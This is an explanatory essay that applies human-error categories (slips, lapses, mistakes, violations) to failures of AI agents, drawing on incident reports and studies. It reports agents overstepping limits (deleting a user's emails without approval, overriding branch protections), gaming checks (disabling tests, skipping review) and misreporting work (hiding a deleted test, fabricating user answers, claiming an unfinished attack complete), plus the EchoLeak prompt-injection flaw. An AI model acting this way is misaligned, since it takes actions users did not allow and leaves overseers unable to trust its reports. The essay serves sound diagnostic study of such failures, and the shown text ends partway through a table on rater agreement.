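SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." Yue's question mentioned the instruction, so the agent could have made this apparent admission of a violation without having had the instruction in its prompt when it deleted the emails. Even if the instruction was still there, the agent may not have used it until Yue asked. GPT-4o's results in *TriggerBench* show the same difference between answering a question about a fact and acting on it unprompted. Reason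 describes something similar in people, who can forget why they opened the refrigerator and remember when reminded shortly afterwards.

There is also no direct evidence that compaction removed the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page attributes that explanation to Yue, and the published accounts do not include the compaction summary. Another user suggested that OpenClaw had other instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that they had deleted all the ones they could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act whether or not it had lost the instruction to wait.

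### A controlled version of the inbox case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent was told to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, it was compacted into a summary. The researchers made 20 of these summaries and continued from each one five times, using neutral messages such as "Keep going."

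The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 28 of those, which fits Yue's explanation. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the 75 sessions in which the summary omitted the instruction, compared with 8% of the 25 in which the summary kept it. These percentages are rough because the 25 sessions came from only five summaries.

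When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore seems to explain more than half of the sessions with deletions. It can't explain the remaining 13, in which the agent had just received the instruction again. In one of these, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

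### Separating a lapse from a violation

An investigator with access to the agent's records could use three kinds of evidence to distinguish a lapse from a violation. The table shows what each would look like in the inbox case. The middle two columns both describe lapses.

| Evidence | Instruction missing from the prompt | Instruction present but not used | Instruction deliberately broken |
|---|---|---|---|
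| The model's input just before the first deletion | No instruction to wait | Instruction to wait | Instruction to wait |
| The agent's reasoning at that step | No mention of approval | No mention of approval | Mentions the instruction and decides to go ahead |
| Reruns with the instruction repeated in the latest message | The agent usually waits | The agent usually waits | The agent usually still deletes |

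The model's input is the most direct evidence, because it shows whether the instruction was still there. The reasoning is weaker, since an agent can leave out something that influenced it. If the reasoning doesn't mention approval, the reruns matter more. They should include a control that adds an unrelated sentence of similar length, in case any new message makes the agent more cautious. To test the other explanation for Yue's case, the investigator could also remove any remaining instructions to be proactive and see whether the deletions stop.

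The reruns have to start from the agent's files as they were before the incident. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent later edited its MEMORY.md file, whose contents survive compaction. If the agent added the instruction there, a rerun with the current file would not reproduce the original conditions.

Without these records, "apparent lapse" is a reasonable label for the first deletions. The controlled experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of error, but not that it did so in Yue's inbox.

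The loss of an earlier instruction can't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue sent new messages. The harness may have held those messages until the agent finished its current run, in which case the model had not yet seen them. If they did reach the model, the investigator would have to examine its reasoning after each one. The screenshots alone don't show whether the model received them.

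## Identifying mistakes, where the decision itself is wrong

In a pure mistake, an agent's reasoning, decision and action all agree, but the plan is wrong for the goal. Suppose the trading agent expects a bad earnings report, decides to sell 100 shares and sells them, although the figures in its prompt suggested a good report. Its log contains no contradiction, so someone looking for mismatches would miss the mistake.

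Some mistakes show up as mismatches, so they can look like slips. An agent may write down a rule and then make a decision that conflicts with it. It may also misunderstand a tool and send an order that does something other than what it decided.

### Decisions that contradict their own premises

Suppose the agent writes, "Before earnings, I cut any holding above 5% of the portfolio. Stock 0417 is at 8%. The company looks healthy. Decision: hold." It then places no order. The action matches the decision, so the mismatch is between the reasoning and the decision. Poker agents made the same kind of mistake when they announced a more cautious action than their own calculations supported.

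This could be a rule-based mistake, specifically a failure to apply a good rule. The agent had the rule and the facts but formed a different plan and carried it out. The action went as planned, so it isn't a slip by Reason's second question. The remark about the company's health hints that a vaguer rule, such as "keep healthy companies", may have overridden the explicit one.

But an agent can also make a slip, an error of execution, while writing out its reasoning. It may have meant to apply its 5% rule and written "hold" by accident, much as a person can add up a bill correctly and write down the wrong total. A slip is more plausible when the passage gives no reason for departing from the rule.

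The disagreement is over whether the agent intended to follow the rule or to hold the shares, and Reason's questions don't settle that. Knowing what the agent usually does helps, so an investigator can keep the reasoning up to the word "Decision" and rerun the rest 100 times. If the agent nearly always decides to sell, the original "hold" was a slip. If it usually decides to hold, the error is systematic and "rule-based mistake" is the better label.

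The investigator should also check whether the agent can apply the rule at all. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, used to find which questions a model could answer without a calculator or search engine. Each question was run ten times without tools and counted as within the model's ability only if all ten answers were correct. The investigator can test the 5% rule the same way, by repeatedly giving the agent a list of holdings, with no news about the companies, and asking which ones to cut. If the agent fails this simpler test, it probably doesn't understand the rule or can't do the comparison. If it passes every time, something else in the full task is causing the mistake.

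The label also depends on whether the agent accepted the rule, which was assigned to the poker agents. An agent that knowingly departs from an assigned rule because it prefers its own judgment is closer to committing a violation than making a mistake. But the poker agent that judged 0.42 "not significantly above" 0.30 seems to have tried to apply the rule and done it badly, which is a mistake.

### A misunderstood order field

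A mistake can also come from misunderstanding a tool. Dalhousie University's *Classification of errors (Norman, 1981)* gives the example of a user who tries to close a window by dragging it to the trash can. The user carries out the intended action but misunderstands how the system works.

Now suppose the trading agent uses an interface with a single quantity field, in which positive numbers buy and negative numbers sell. The agent means to sell 100 shares and sends 100. Here are two invented logs of that order:

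```
Log A
Reasoning  I should reduce the position. The quantity field takes the
           number of shares to trade. Decision: sell 100 shares.
Order      {"stock_id": "0417", "quantity": 100}
Effect     Holding: 600 shares of stock 0417.
```

Log B
Reasoning  I should reduce the position. Negative quantities sell.
           Decision: sell 100 shares, so the quantity is -100.
Order      {"stock_id": "0417", "quantity": 100}
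Effect     Holding: 600 shares of stock 0417.
```

The orders and effects are identical in both logs. In log A, the order follows from the agent's false belief about the field, so the error is a mistake. In log B, the agent works out the correct value but then leaves out the minus sign, which looks like a true sign flip.

A real log may contain only "Decision: sell 100 shares" and the order, without either explanation. The investigator then needs other evidence. The table shows what to expect in each case.

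| Test | The agent misunderstands the field | The agent made a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the order 100 times with the same reasoning | Nearly always 100 | Nearly always −100 |
| Look at the agent's other orders | Purchases are right and sales are wrong | Most purchases and sales are right |
| Ask what a quantity of 100 does | "It trades 100 shares" | "It buys 100 shares" |
| Add the sign rule to the prompt and rerun | Most of the errors stop | The few errors may continue |

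The agent's purchases in the middle column are correct only because buying takes a positive number. An agent with this misunderstanding could trade for weeks without an error if it never needed to sell.

The investigator should ask about the field in a separate run, with the same tool description in the prompt. A wrong answer is good evidence of a mistake, but a correct answer is weaker evidence of a slip, because the question may make the agent read the description more carefully than it did when trading. In Okcu and colleagues' grid world, the model could say that a direction was blocked and still choose it. The investigator can avoid drawing attention to the field by instead asking the agent to write an order selling five shares of another stock.

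The agent's next step can also help identify a mistake. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), people can detect mistakes only with feedback. Rereading the order in log A wouldn't help the agent notice its mistake, since the order is what it meant to send, but seeing the new holding of 600 shares might. If the agent responds by sending another 100 to complete the sale and ends up with 700 shares, it almost certainly misunderstands the field.

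If the tool description never mentioned the sign rule, the agent still made a mistake in Reason's sense, because it acted as planned on a false belief, but the developer needs to fix the description.

### Correct calculations and greedy choices

Models commonly work out one thing and do another, a mismatch called the knowing-doing gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case in which a model writes a correct Python algorithm when asked how to solve a problem, but doesn't follow that algorithm when asked to solve the problem.

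*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap with a bandit task, a standard test of how an agent balances trying new options against using the best one it knows. The agent has 50 presses on a row of coloured buttons to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the agent doesn't know.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to follow the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm. This gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

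```
UCB = m + √(2 ln t / n)

m   the button's average reward so far
t   the number of presses so far, on all buttons
n   the number of presses of this button
```

The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the agent presses a button more often. A button the agent has never pressed has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before repeating any.

The model had to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. Schmied and colleagues counted its rationale as correct if the button that scored highest in its calculations also scored highest in a true calculation. By this measure, 87% of rationales were correct. But when the rationale was correct, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the greedy choice, the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. These figures are approximate,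 since Schmied and colleagues also report a greedy share of 64% in the paper's introduction and 89% correct rationales in an appendix.

One published response shows where the break occurs. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and it wrote these scores:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Score the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.92 | 1.47 |
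| Others | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

The model's arithmetic is poor. For the rewards listed, the formula gives about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green. The errors don't affect the right choice, because any untried button beats both. The model wrote that it would explore the other buttons later and that green had the highest score, then pressed green.

The stated decision and the action agree, so the contradiction is within the reasoning. "Correct rationale" here means that the numbers supported choosing the right button, even if the model concluded otherwise.

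The false statement that green had the highest score could be a slip, but the model produced it at temperature zero, so random sampling does not explain it. The overall results also suggest a mistake. The researchers count choosing the greedy button as optimal when it has the highest score of all, so every choice they counted as greedy passed over at least one untried button. An error that occurs in most decisions and always takes the same form looks like the result of a competing rule, perhaps "stay with what has worked".

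In another experiment that supports this, the researchers made the agent try every button at the start, and Gemma2 27B performed almost as well as the UCB algorithm. It could choose well among buttons it had already tried.

The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, had a different bias. When the researchers filled its history with many repeated presses of one button, it chose that button up to 96% of the time, even when another had given higher rewards, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Reason also lists frequency bias among the causes of human mistakes, and his principle of under-specification predicts this kind of default to a common response.

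Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on the task. Each model wrote its own reasoning and chose a button, and training made the reasoning and choices that earned more reward more likely. After training, the reward both models earned was closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried at least once rose by 12%. It also copied frequent actions less often. For histories with up to ten repetitions, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% with ordinary training to 70%.

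The paper concludes that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. That is plausible, since the trained models explored more, but the 87% and 58% come from the 27B model without this training, and the paper gives no comparable figures for a trained model. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests a simpler workaround in which the model writes the algorithm as code and a computer runs it.

### Knowing which tools a task needs

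Reasoning before acting can also narrow the gap, but the evidence is mixed. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed external tools, such as a source of live data, some needed only the model's own abilities, such as translation, and the rest needed both.

The researchers tested each model in two ways. To measure knowing, they asked it which tools a task required, without letting it do the task. To measure acting, they let it do the task freely and recorded the tools it used. They then calculated a directional gap:

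```
gap = (% of tasks with knowing right and acting wrong)
      − (% of tasks with knowing wrong and acting right)
```

On tasks that needed external tools, the gap for Qwen3-235B was 42.58 points in the version that answers directly and 1.96 points in the one that reasons first. The share of tasks in which the model knew the right tools but used the wrong ones, or none, fell from 43.87% to 4.31%. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model turn a correct judgment into the matching tool call.

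The improvement did not extend to the other tasks. The table compares versions of two models with and without reasoning.

| Tools the task needs | Qwen3-235B, without | Qwen3-235B, with | Claude Sonnet 4.5, without | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External tools only | +42.58 | +1.96 | +10.00 | +3.87 |
| Some external tools | −4.35 | −9.16 | −5.97 | −13.92 |
| No external tools | −37.18 | +6.28 | +8.55 | +33.67 |

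When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, it was better at recognising that a task needed no tools, but it often called them anyway. Reasoning doesn't guarantee a small gap on tool tasks either, since DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, had a gap of 44.51 points on them.

The 42.58 figure may also overstate Qwen3-235B's ability to identify which tools a task needs, because some of its correct answers may come from a tendency to say that tools are needed. Without reasoning, it named the right tools in about 97% of the tasks that needed them, but correctly said that no tool was necessary in only 8% of the tasks that needed none. A model that named every available tool would get a similar pattern of scores.

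The knowing and acting answers come from separate runs, so a mismatch between them may not appear as a contradiction in a single log. For example, a model might name a search tool when asked but never mention searching while doing the task.

Without asking the models, Cheng and colleagues compared each model's tool calls with its success over the ten runs without tools. They also trained probes on each model's internal activity to detect whether it represented the need for a tool. Across four small models, tool use failed to match need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. Most of these errors arose between representing the need and making the call. This suggests that the models failed to act on information they had, which an investigator with only the written log would not see.

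### Correct diagnoses and poor orders

An agent can also understand a situation correctly and still make a bad decision, without contradicting anything it wrote. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests this with a simulated business that imports electronics. For 26 weeks, the agent decides how many units to order and how to ship them, and it must write a rationale with every order.

Six hidden conditions affect the business, including demand, port congestion and the health of a supplier. The agent sees only symptoms, such as a longer wait for ships to unload. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Every unit of unmet demand costs $20, and every unit in stock or on the way costs $1 a week.

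The researchers compared each agent's total cost with the costs of two programs. A simple program orders up to a fixed stock level every week and ignores the symptoms. A more sophisticated one, the oracle, uses the same weekly observations as the agent to estimate the hidden conditions, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action. The skill score shows where the agent falls between them:

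```
skill = (simple program's cost − agent's cost)
        / (simple program's cost − oracle's cost)
```

In one simulation, the simple program spent $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 compared with the simple program and the oracle saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. The oracle has one advantage in that it knows the exact probabilities behind the hidden conditions, while the agent gets only a description of them.

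Four models each ran the business in 50 simulations. A separate language model read the rationales and recorded which problems they named.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill | Simulations in which it beat the simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

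The models were about equally good at spotting problems, usually within a week, but differed greatly in what they did next. The two with negative scores did worse on average than a program that ignored the symptoms, even though they named problems slightly sooner than the others.

Some agents did too little. In week 16 of one simulation, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing, reasoning that the 104 units in transit would cover four to five weeks of demand. Many of those units were stuck behind the congestion. A sea order placed that week would have arrived three weeks later, about when the port cleared. The agent went four weeks in a row without stock, and each week cost between $660 and $823.

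Other agents did too much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more, even though 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. Its skill score for that simulation was −1.45.

A decision can be wrong without any mismatch between reasoning and action. Claude's order of zero units followed from its argument that enough units were already coming. The argument was wrong because Claude had counted delayed units as available stock. It would have been a contradiction if Claude had written "order 40 units by sea" and then ordered none.

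Claude's error fits Reason's description of misapplying a good rule. Counting units in transit before ordering more is normally sensible, and the simple program does it too. The agent saw that the port was congested but didn't conclude that the rule needed adjusting. To decide how much to order, an agent that knows about the congestion still has to work out when its shipments will arrive and what a shortage would cost, and it can get either wrong.

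Deb and Krishnan also report that, in simulations with long-lasting problems, shortages occurred in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly diagnosed a problem. This rate can't be used to count contradictions, because a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier, and the worst weeks are easier to diagnose and harder to get through without a shortage. Across all the simulations, Claude ran short in 34% of the problem weeks it diagnosed and only 19% of those it missed. The rate also leaves out overspending, which is why the two models with the lowest skill scores do relatively well on it.

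Giving an agent a better diagnosis may not improve its plan. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to estimate what three open models had inferred about their opponents in strategic games. Acting optimally on those inferences would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. But when the researchers put the inferences into the prompt, the models' payoffs did not consistently improve.

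## Handling cases that none of the three classes fits

Some mismatches fall outside the three classes of slips, lapses and mistakes. An agent may break a rule it knows, give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice, act without recording any reason, or report work it has not done. Each of these cases needs its own label, and each label requires different evidence.

### Knowing departures from a rule

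To call an agent's action a violation, an investigator has to show that the rule was in the model's input and applied to the task, that nobody had given permission to ignore it, and that the agent decided to break it, which is the hardest part to establish.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Zhang counted two behaviours. In *monitor evasion*, the agent weakens a test, review or other check on its work without the user's permission. In *overselling*, it describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports.

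A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session using written instructions. For monitor evasion, it had to identify a check that applied to the work, then an act that weakened the check, and then determine whether the user had permitted the act. "Just get it done" did not count as permission, but a "yes" did if the agent had just proposed skipping the check. The judge called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. While refining the instructions, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against every severe verdict, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

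| Source of sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| *SWE-chat* | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The severe rates of about 2% apply only to the public sessions, not to all 8,600. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about code review. A session with no checks can't contain monitor evasion, so the evasion rate depends on how many rules users set as well as on how agents treat them. Most of the public sessions used a single model, Claude Opus 4.6.

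An agent that wrongly believed a check did not apply could still count as evading it, so the 14.7% includes some mistakes as well as violations. The severe cases are closer to violations, because the judge had instructions not to call a case severe if the agent had only got a fact wrong.

In one severe case, the user had started a formal delivery process with the command /nw-deliver. The agent reasoned that "the user explicitly requested /nw-deliver, so I should respect that". It then gave a reason for setting this rule aside, describing the job as a "small, well-defined fix". It wrote, "Let me just build it directly," and did so. If reruns show that this reasoning guided the action, the case is a violation.

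Transluce also reports agents that reasoned they should not disable tests and then disabled them without telling the user. When the reasoning stops at "I shouldn't", there are three possible explanations:

- **A violation.** The agent still accepted that the rule applied and broke it.
- **An unrecorded change of mind.** The agent may have concluded, without writing it down, that the rule did not cover this test. If that conclusion was wrong, the error is a mistake.
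- **A slip.** The agent meant to leave the tests on but wrote a command that turned them off.

An action can be too complex to be the result of a slip, such as writing one wrong word. One agent wrote a loop that added a line to the TypeScript files in two directories so that the type checker would skip them. Another agent found that a project required a review and a passing test before anyone could merge code into the main branch. It removed both requirements, merged its code, and then restored the requirements.

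A single option in a command is more ambiguous. One agent, asked to create a pull request, added `--no-verify` to its first attempt to save the code. This option skips the project's automatic checks. No check had blocked the agent, and its reasoning did not mention the checks. Transluce treats the option as a habit. If the agent had first written that it would run the checks, this would be a good candidate for a strong habit intrusion. But it had not written this, so the command did not contradict its stated reasoning.

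An investigator can rerun the step from the end of the agent's reasoning. If the agent nearly always leaves the tests on, the original action was probably a slip. If it usually disables them, the investigator can add a sentence to the rule, such as "This includes tests that were failing before you started." An agent that misjudged the rule's scope should now comply, while one that keeps disabling the tests is more likely to be committing a violation. The rerun should also include a plain reminder of the original rule, since an agent that complies after the reminder may have had a lapse.

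*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes two relevant failures. In "half-acknowledgment", the agent identifies a constraint and then rationalises going ahead. In "risk signal blindness", it reads a warning and ignores it. Half-acknowledgment may be a violation, but risk signal blindness could equally be a lapse, because the warning may have had no effect on the agent's decision.

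Permission can be unclear too. One agent repeatedly overrode the protections on a project's main branch, and the user responded by asking it to commit more changes. Transluce suggests that such users may have found the shortcut convenient. An investigator should ask the user before calling the later overrides violations.

### Rationales composed to fit a choice

Suppose the trading agent bought 100 shares because an old plan required it, and then entered "reduce the position" in the order's reason field. The error is in the stated reason, so "after-the-fact rationale" is a better label than "slip".

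"After the fact" here means after the choice, which can come well before the action. In the grid world described earlier, the model's preferred move had usually stopped changing long before the model stated it. The position of a rationale in the log therefore can't show whether it guided the choice, but the edit and swap tests can.

A rationale written later can still be true. A driver who brakes before thinking may correctly explain afterwards that a child ran into the road. To show that the trading agent's account is false, an investigator has to test the reason it gave. If the agent cited tomorrow's earnings report, the investigator can remove the report from the prompt and rerun the whole step several times. If the agent buys just as often but cites something else, it probably did not buy because of the report in the original run.

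In *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, Beyer (2026) uses the name "Retrospective Coherence Bias" for the error that occurs when a researcher asks an AI what went wrong, the AI builds a tidy explanation backwards from the outcome, and the researcher accepts it and moves on. Beyer, who had no previous experience with AI, used Claude for legal research and sorted its errors into 22 patterns over more than 660 hours, modelling the scheme on aviation and medical error reporting. Beyer considers such after-the-fact explanations almost always wrong. One user's sessions cannot establish that, but the experiments on faithfulness give independent reasons not to rely on them.

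Labelling the rationale doesn't classify the action, so if the purchase harmed the owner's interests, the investigator still has to find out what caused it. The old plan may have been wrong from the start, which would make the purchase a mistake, or the agent may have lost an instruction cancelling the plan, which would make the purchase a lapse.

### Actions with no recorded reason

*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor named Matt Smith who gave an AI agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in an online cart, though eggs were not on the list. Smith checked out, and the 72 eggs arrived in November 2026.

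When Smith asked for an explanation, the agent replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but Smith pointed out that the list had no such line. The agent answered, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

The suggestion about a misread line is an after-the-fact rationale, and the list shows it was false. The final admission is no more reliable, because the agent offered it only after Smith had rejected the previous explanation, and the agent had no record to base it on. Only the first statement, that there was no note, helps an investigator.

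Reason's first question excludes acts with no prior intention, but a missing note does not show that the agent had no intention. The agent may have written its reason in text that the harness later deleted, or it may have chosen the eggs without writing anything.

Reason's own examples also make the boundary less sharp than it seems from the question. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, someone wanders into the bathroom and brushes their teeth without intending to. Reason classes this as a strong habit intrusion, a kind of slip, because familiar surroundings set off a familiar routine. An agent filling a grocery cart might add eggs in a similar way, because they are a common purchase.

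The website's record of the cart would be the best place to start. The eggs could have been left over from an earlier order rather than added by the agent. If the agent did add them, the tool call should show whether it asked for four cartons or for some other quantity that the shop misinterpreted. The text just before the call might mention a past order or a recipe. If the agent inferred from past orders that Smith needed eggs, it made a mistake.

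If the text contains nothing relevant, the investigator can give the agent the same photo and an empty cart 100 times. Frequent egg orders would suggest that something in the input, such as a purchase history, prompts them, and removing parts of the input could show which part is responsible. A single egg order in 100 would suggest chance. The investigator could also try other lists and record any extra items the agent orders. If these are usually common groceries, "habit" reasonably describes the pattern.

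Without those records, we can only describe the egg order as an "action with no recorded reason." Smith called it a hallucination, but that word could mean a misread photo, an invented item, or a wrong inference about what was needed.

### False reports of completed work

An agent can also act as it decided to and then misreport what it did. In an example from Zhang, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent could not get one of them to work and deleted it. It wrote "There's one test that I removed" in its reasoning, but in its summary for the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and did not mention the deletion.

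The mismatch is between the action and the later report. Writing the report is itself an action, so an investigator can ask how it went wrong. This agent noted the deletion in its reasoning immediately before it wrote the report, so a lapse is unlikely. It may have left the deletion out deliberately, which would be a violation if it had been told to report accurately. Or it may have judged one test too minor to mention, which would be a mistake about what the user needed to know.

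Sometimes an agent has partial evidence for a false or unsupported claim. One agent added a link to a website's menu, published the change and listed the link as "verified working". It had never seen the menu, because the page required a login, and had inferred from the successful publication that the link was there. Transluce counted this as overselling but not as severe, and called it a close decision.

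In a more serious case, the agent had no evidence for its claims. A planning process required it to ask the user questions and record the answers. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned a message that said the user had answered but contained no answer. After each call, the agent's reasoning named a specific option that the user had supposedly selected. The agent then saved these choices in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user, who had seen no questions, asked where the answers had come from.

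The agent's reasoning, file and report agreed, so a check for mismatches between them would have missed the problem. This could be a mistake under Reason's definition, since the agent seems to have acted on a false belief. But Transluce's instructions to its judge distinguish an agent that misreads a test log, which is mistaken, from one that reports an answer with no source, which has fabricated it. The tool's message gave the agent grounds to believe that the user had answered, but not to believe any particular answer. "Fabrication" is therefore a better label for the sixteen choices, and it doesn't require proof that the agent meant to deceive.

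*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure. An agent succeeds at a five-step cyberattack after doing only the first and last steps, but reports completing all five. Bellay and colleagues compare this to a person who feels pressure to report that every prescribed step went well. The comparison describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it, because the example contains no evidence of what produced the report.

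False reports are easier to confirm than the other cases in this section because an investigator can compare each claim with the tool calls and their results, without needing to know whether the agent's reasoning was faithful. Omissions take more work because someone has to check the entire session to show that an agent never ran a required review. Transluce found such cases difficult to identify even with large models as judges.

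### The objection that the classes are too human

The classes of slip, lapse and mistake come from the study of people, who have attention, habits and intentions. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* traces absent-minded errors to three conditions: a routine task in familiar surroundings, attention captured by a worry or a distraction, and a change in the plan or the surroundings. An agent can do routine work and face changes, but it has no obvious equivalent of a worry that distracts it from the task.

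Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models' errors are spread more evenly across subjects than people's, and come with as much confidence as correct answers. For example, a model might correctly explain what makes a product profitable but give a wrong answer about what money is. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, so their errors cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and often knows that they don't understand calculus. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted.

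Many safeguards are designed around the kinds of errors people make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more errors after doing the same task for too long. Hospital staff count surgical instruments because people sometimes leave them inside patients. If an agent's errors follow a different pattern, these safeguards may protect against the wrong errors.

The evidence from agents supports only part of this argument. The poker agent was consistently cautious and the bandit agent preferred familiar buttons, so their errors were far from random. But the errors were not at the edge of the models' knowledge, since the models had often written down the numbers they needed. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention some humanlike patterns, including a bias toward common words and a tendency to overlook facts in the middle of long documents.

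*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because people and language models played the same games without knowing the rules. Researchers recorded what people said as they played and counted execution deviations, where the input differed from the intended operation. They also counted attempts that failed to achieve a goal.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
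| Failed attempts | 1,002 | 822 |
| Later recovered | 916 | 728 |
| Execution deviations | 136 | 7 |
| Later corrected | 134 | 6 |

People made about one execution deviation for every seven failed attempts, while the models made one for every 117. People may have deviated more partly because they can press the wrong key. The researchers could also confirm a deviation only when they knew what the player intended, and people and models may have revealed their intentions to different degrees. Still, the results suggest that slips can be common in people and rare in models even when both fail often. An investigator should not assume that an agent's errors divide among the classes as a person's would.

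But a difference in frequency doesn't make the classes meaningless. A disease can be common in one country and rare in another and still have the same definition in both. The classes would fail for agents only if their definitions depended on something agents lack.

### Borrowing the causes or the stages

Published attempts to apply human-error schemes to agents have borrowed different parts of them. Bellay and colleagues start from the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error, and propose a counterpart for each. Four of them are:

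| Human cause | Proposed counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The task requires more context than the agent can process |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than the model can respond |
| Distraction | Something in the input leads the agent to neglect a policy |
| Pressure | The agent puts time ahead of reflection or accuracy |

The objection is strongest against a list like this. A tired person recovers with rest, but an agent with an overfull prompt recovers only when the harness shortens the prompt, which may delete an instruction. Calling this "fatigue" describes the decline in performance but suggests the wrong cause and remedy. Bellay and colleagues present the list as a direction for research and do not test whether it predicts agents' errors. They also recognise that agents differ greatly from people and recommend redesigning the systems around the agents. An article in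 the workplace-safety magazine ISHN likewise extends a framework for human performance to AI but warns that people and AI fail differently.

Other schemes borrow the stages at which an action can go wrong. Ezell and colleagues took their four stages, from observation to execution, from a method for analysing human error in nuclear power plants. They define an agent's errors as observable flaws in its output or behaviour, and say that their categories do not imply a human-like mental state. Defining errors this way is the best reply to the objection. On this approach, a slip is an action that departs from a correct decision that ordinarily controls it, whether or not attention or habit was involved.

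Researchers have reached similar definitions without starting from human psychology. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts 6,967 agent mistakes into 88 categories. One category, for an action that "does not implement the agent's own (correct) stated intent," nearly matches the definition of a slip. It belongs to a family of execution failures that makes up 45.1% of the total, but that figure is not a rate of slips because the family also includes invalid commands and repeated actions. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes several other schemes that classify failures by where they arise, such as planning, memory or execution.

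Classes based on stages don't depend on attention or habit, but they still require something that counts as the intention. Classifying a case as a violation also requires evidence that the agent recognised the rule.

Ezell and colleagues run into this problem when they analyse EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They conclude that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have recognised the attacker's commands as malicious and complied anyway. The public record does not show which, and they would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to investigate further.

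## Checking that different raters give the same label

The classes are useful only if people who read the same log choose the same class. If one engineer calls a wrong order a slip and another calls it a mistake, the first will add a check on outgoing orders while the second rewrites the tool description. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) calls a taxonomy "a failed taxonomy" if different people cannot apply it reliably.

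### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two raters separately label the same 100 mismatches, with these invented results:

| | B: slip | B: lapse | B: mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: slip** | 62 | 5 | 3 | 70 |
| **A: lapse** | 7 | 12 | 1 | 20 |
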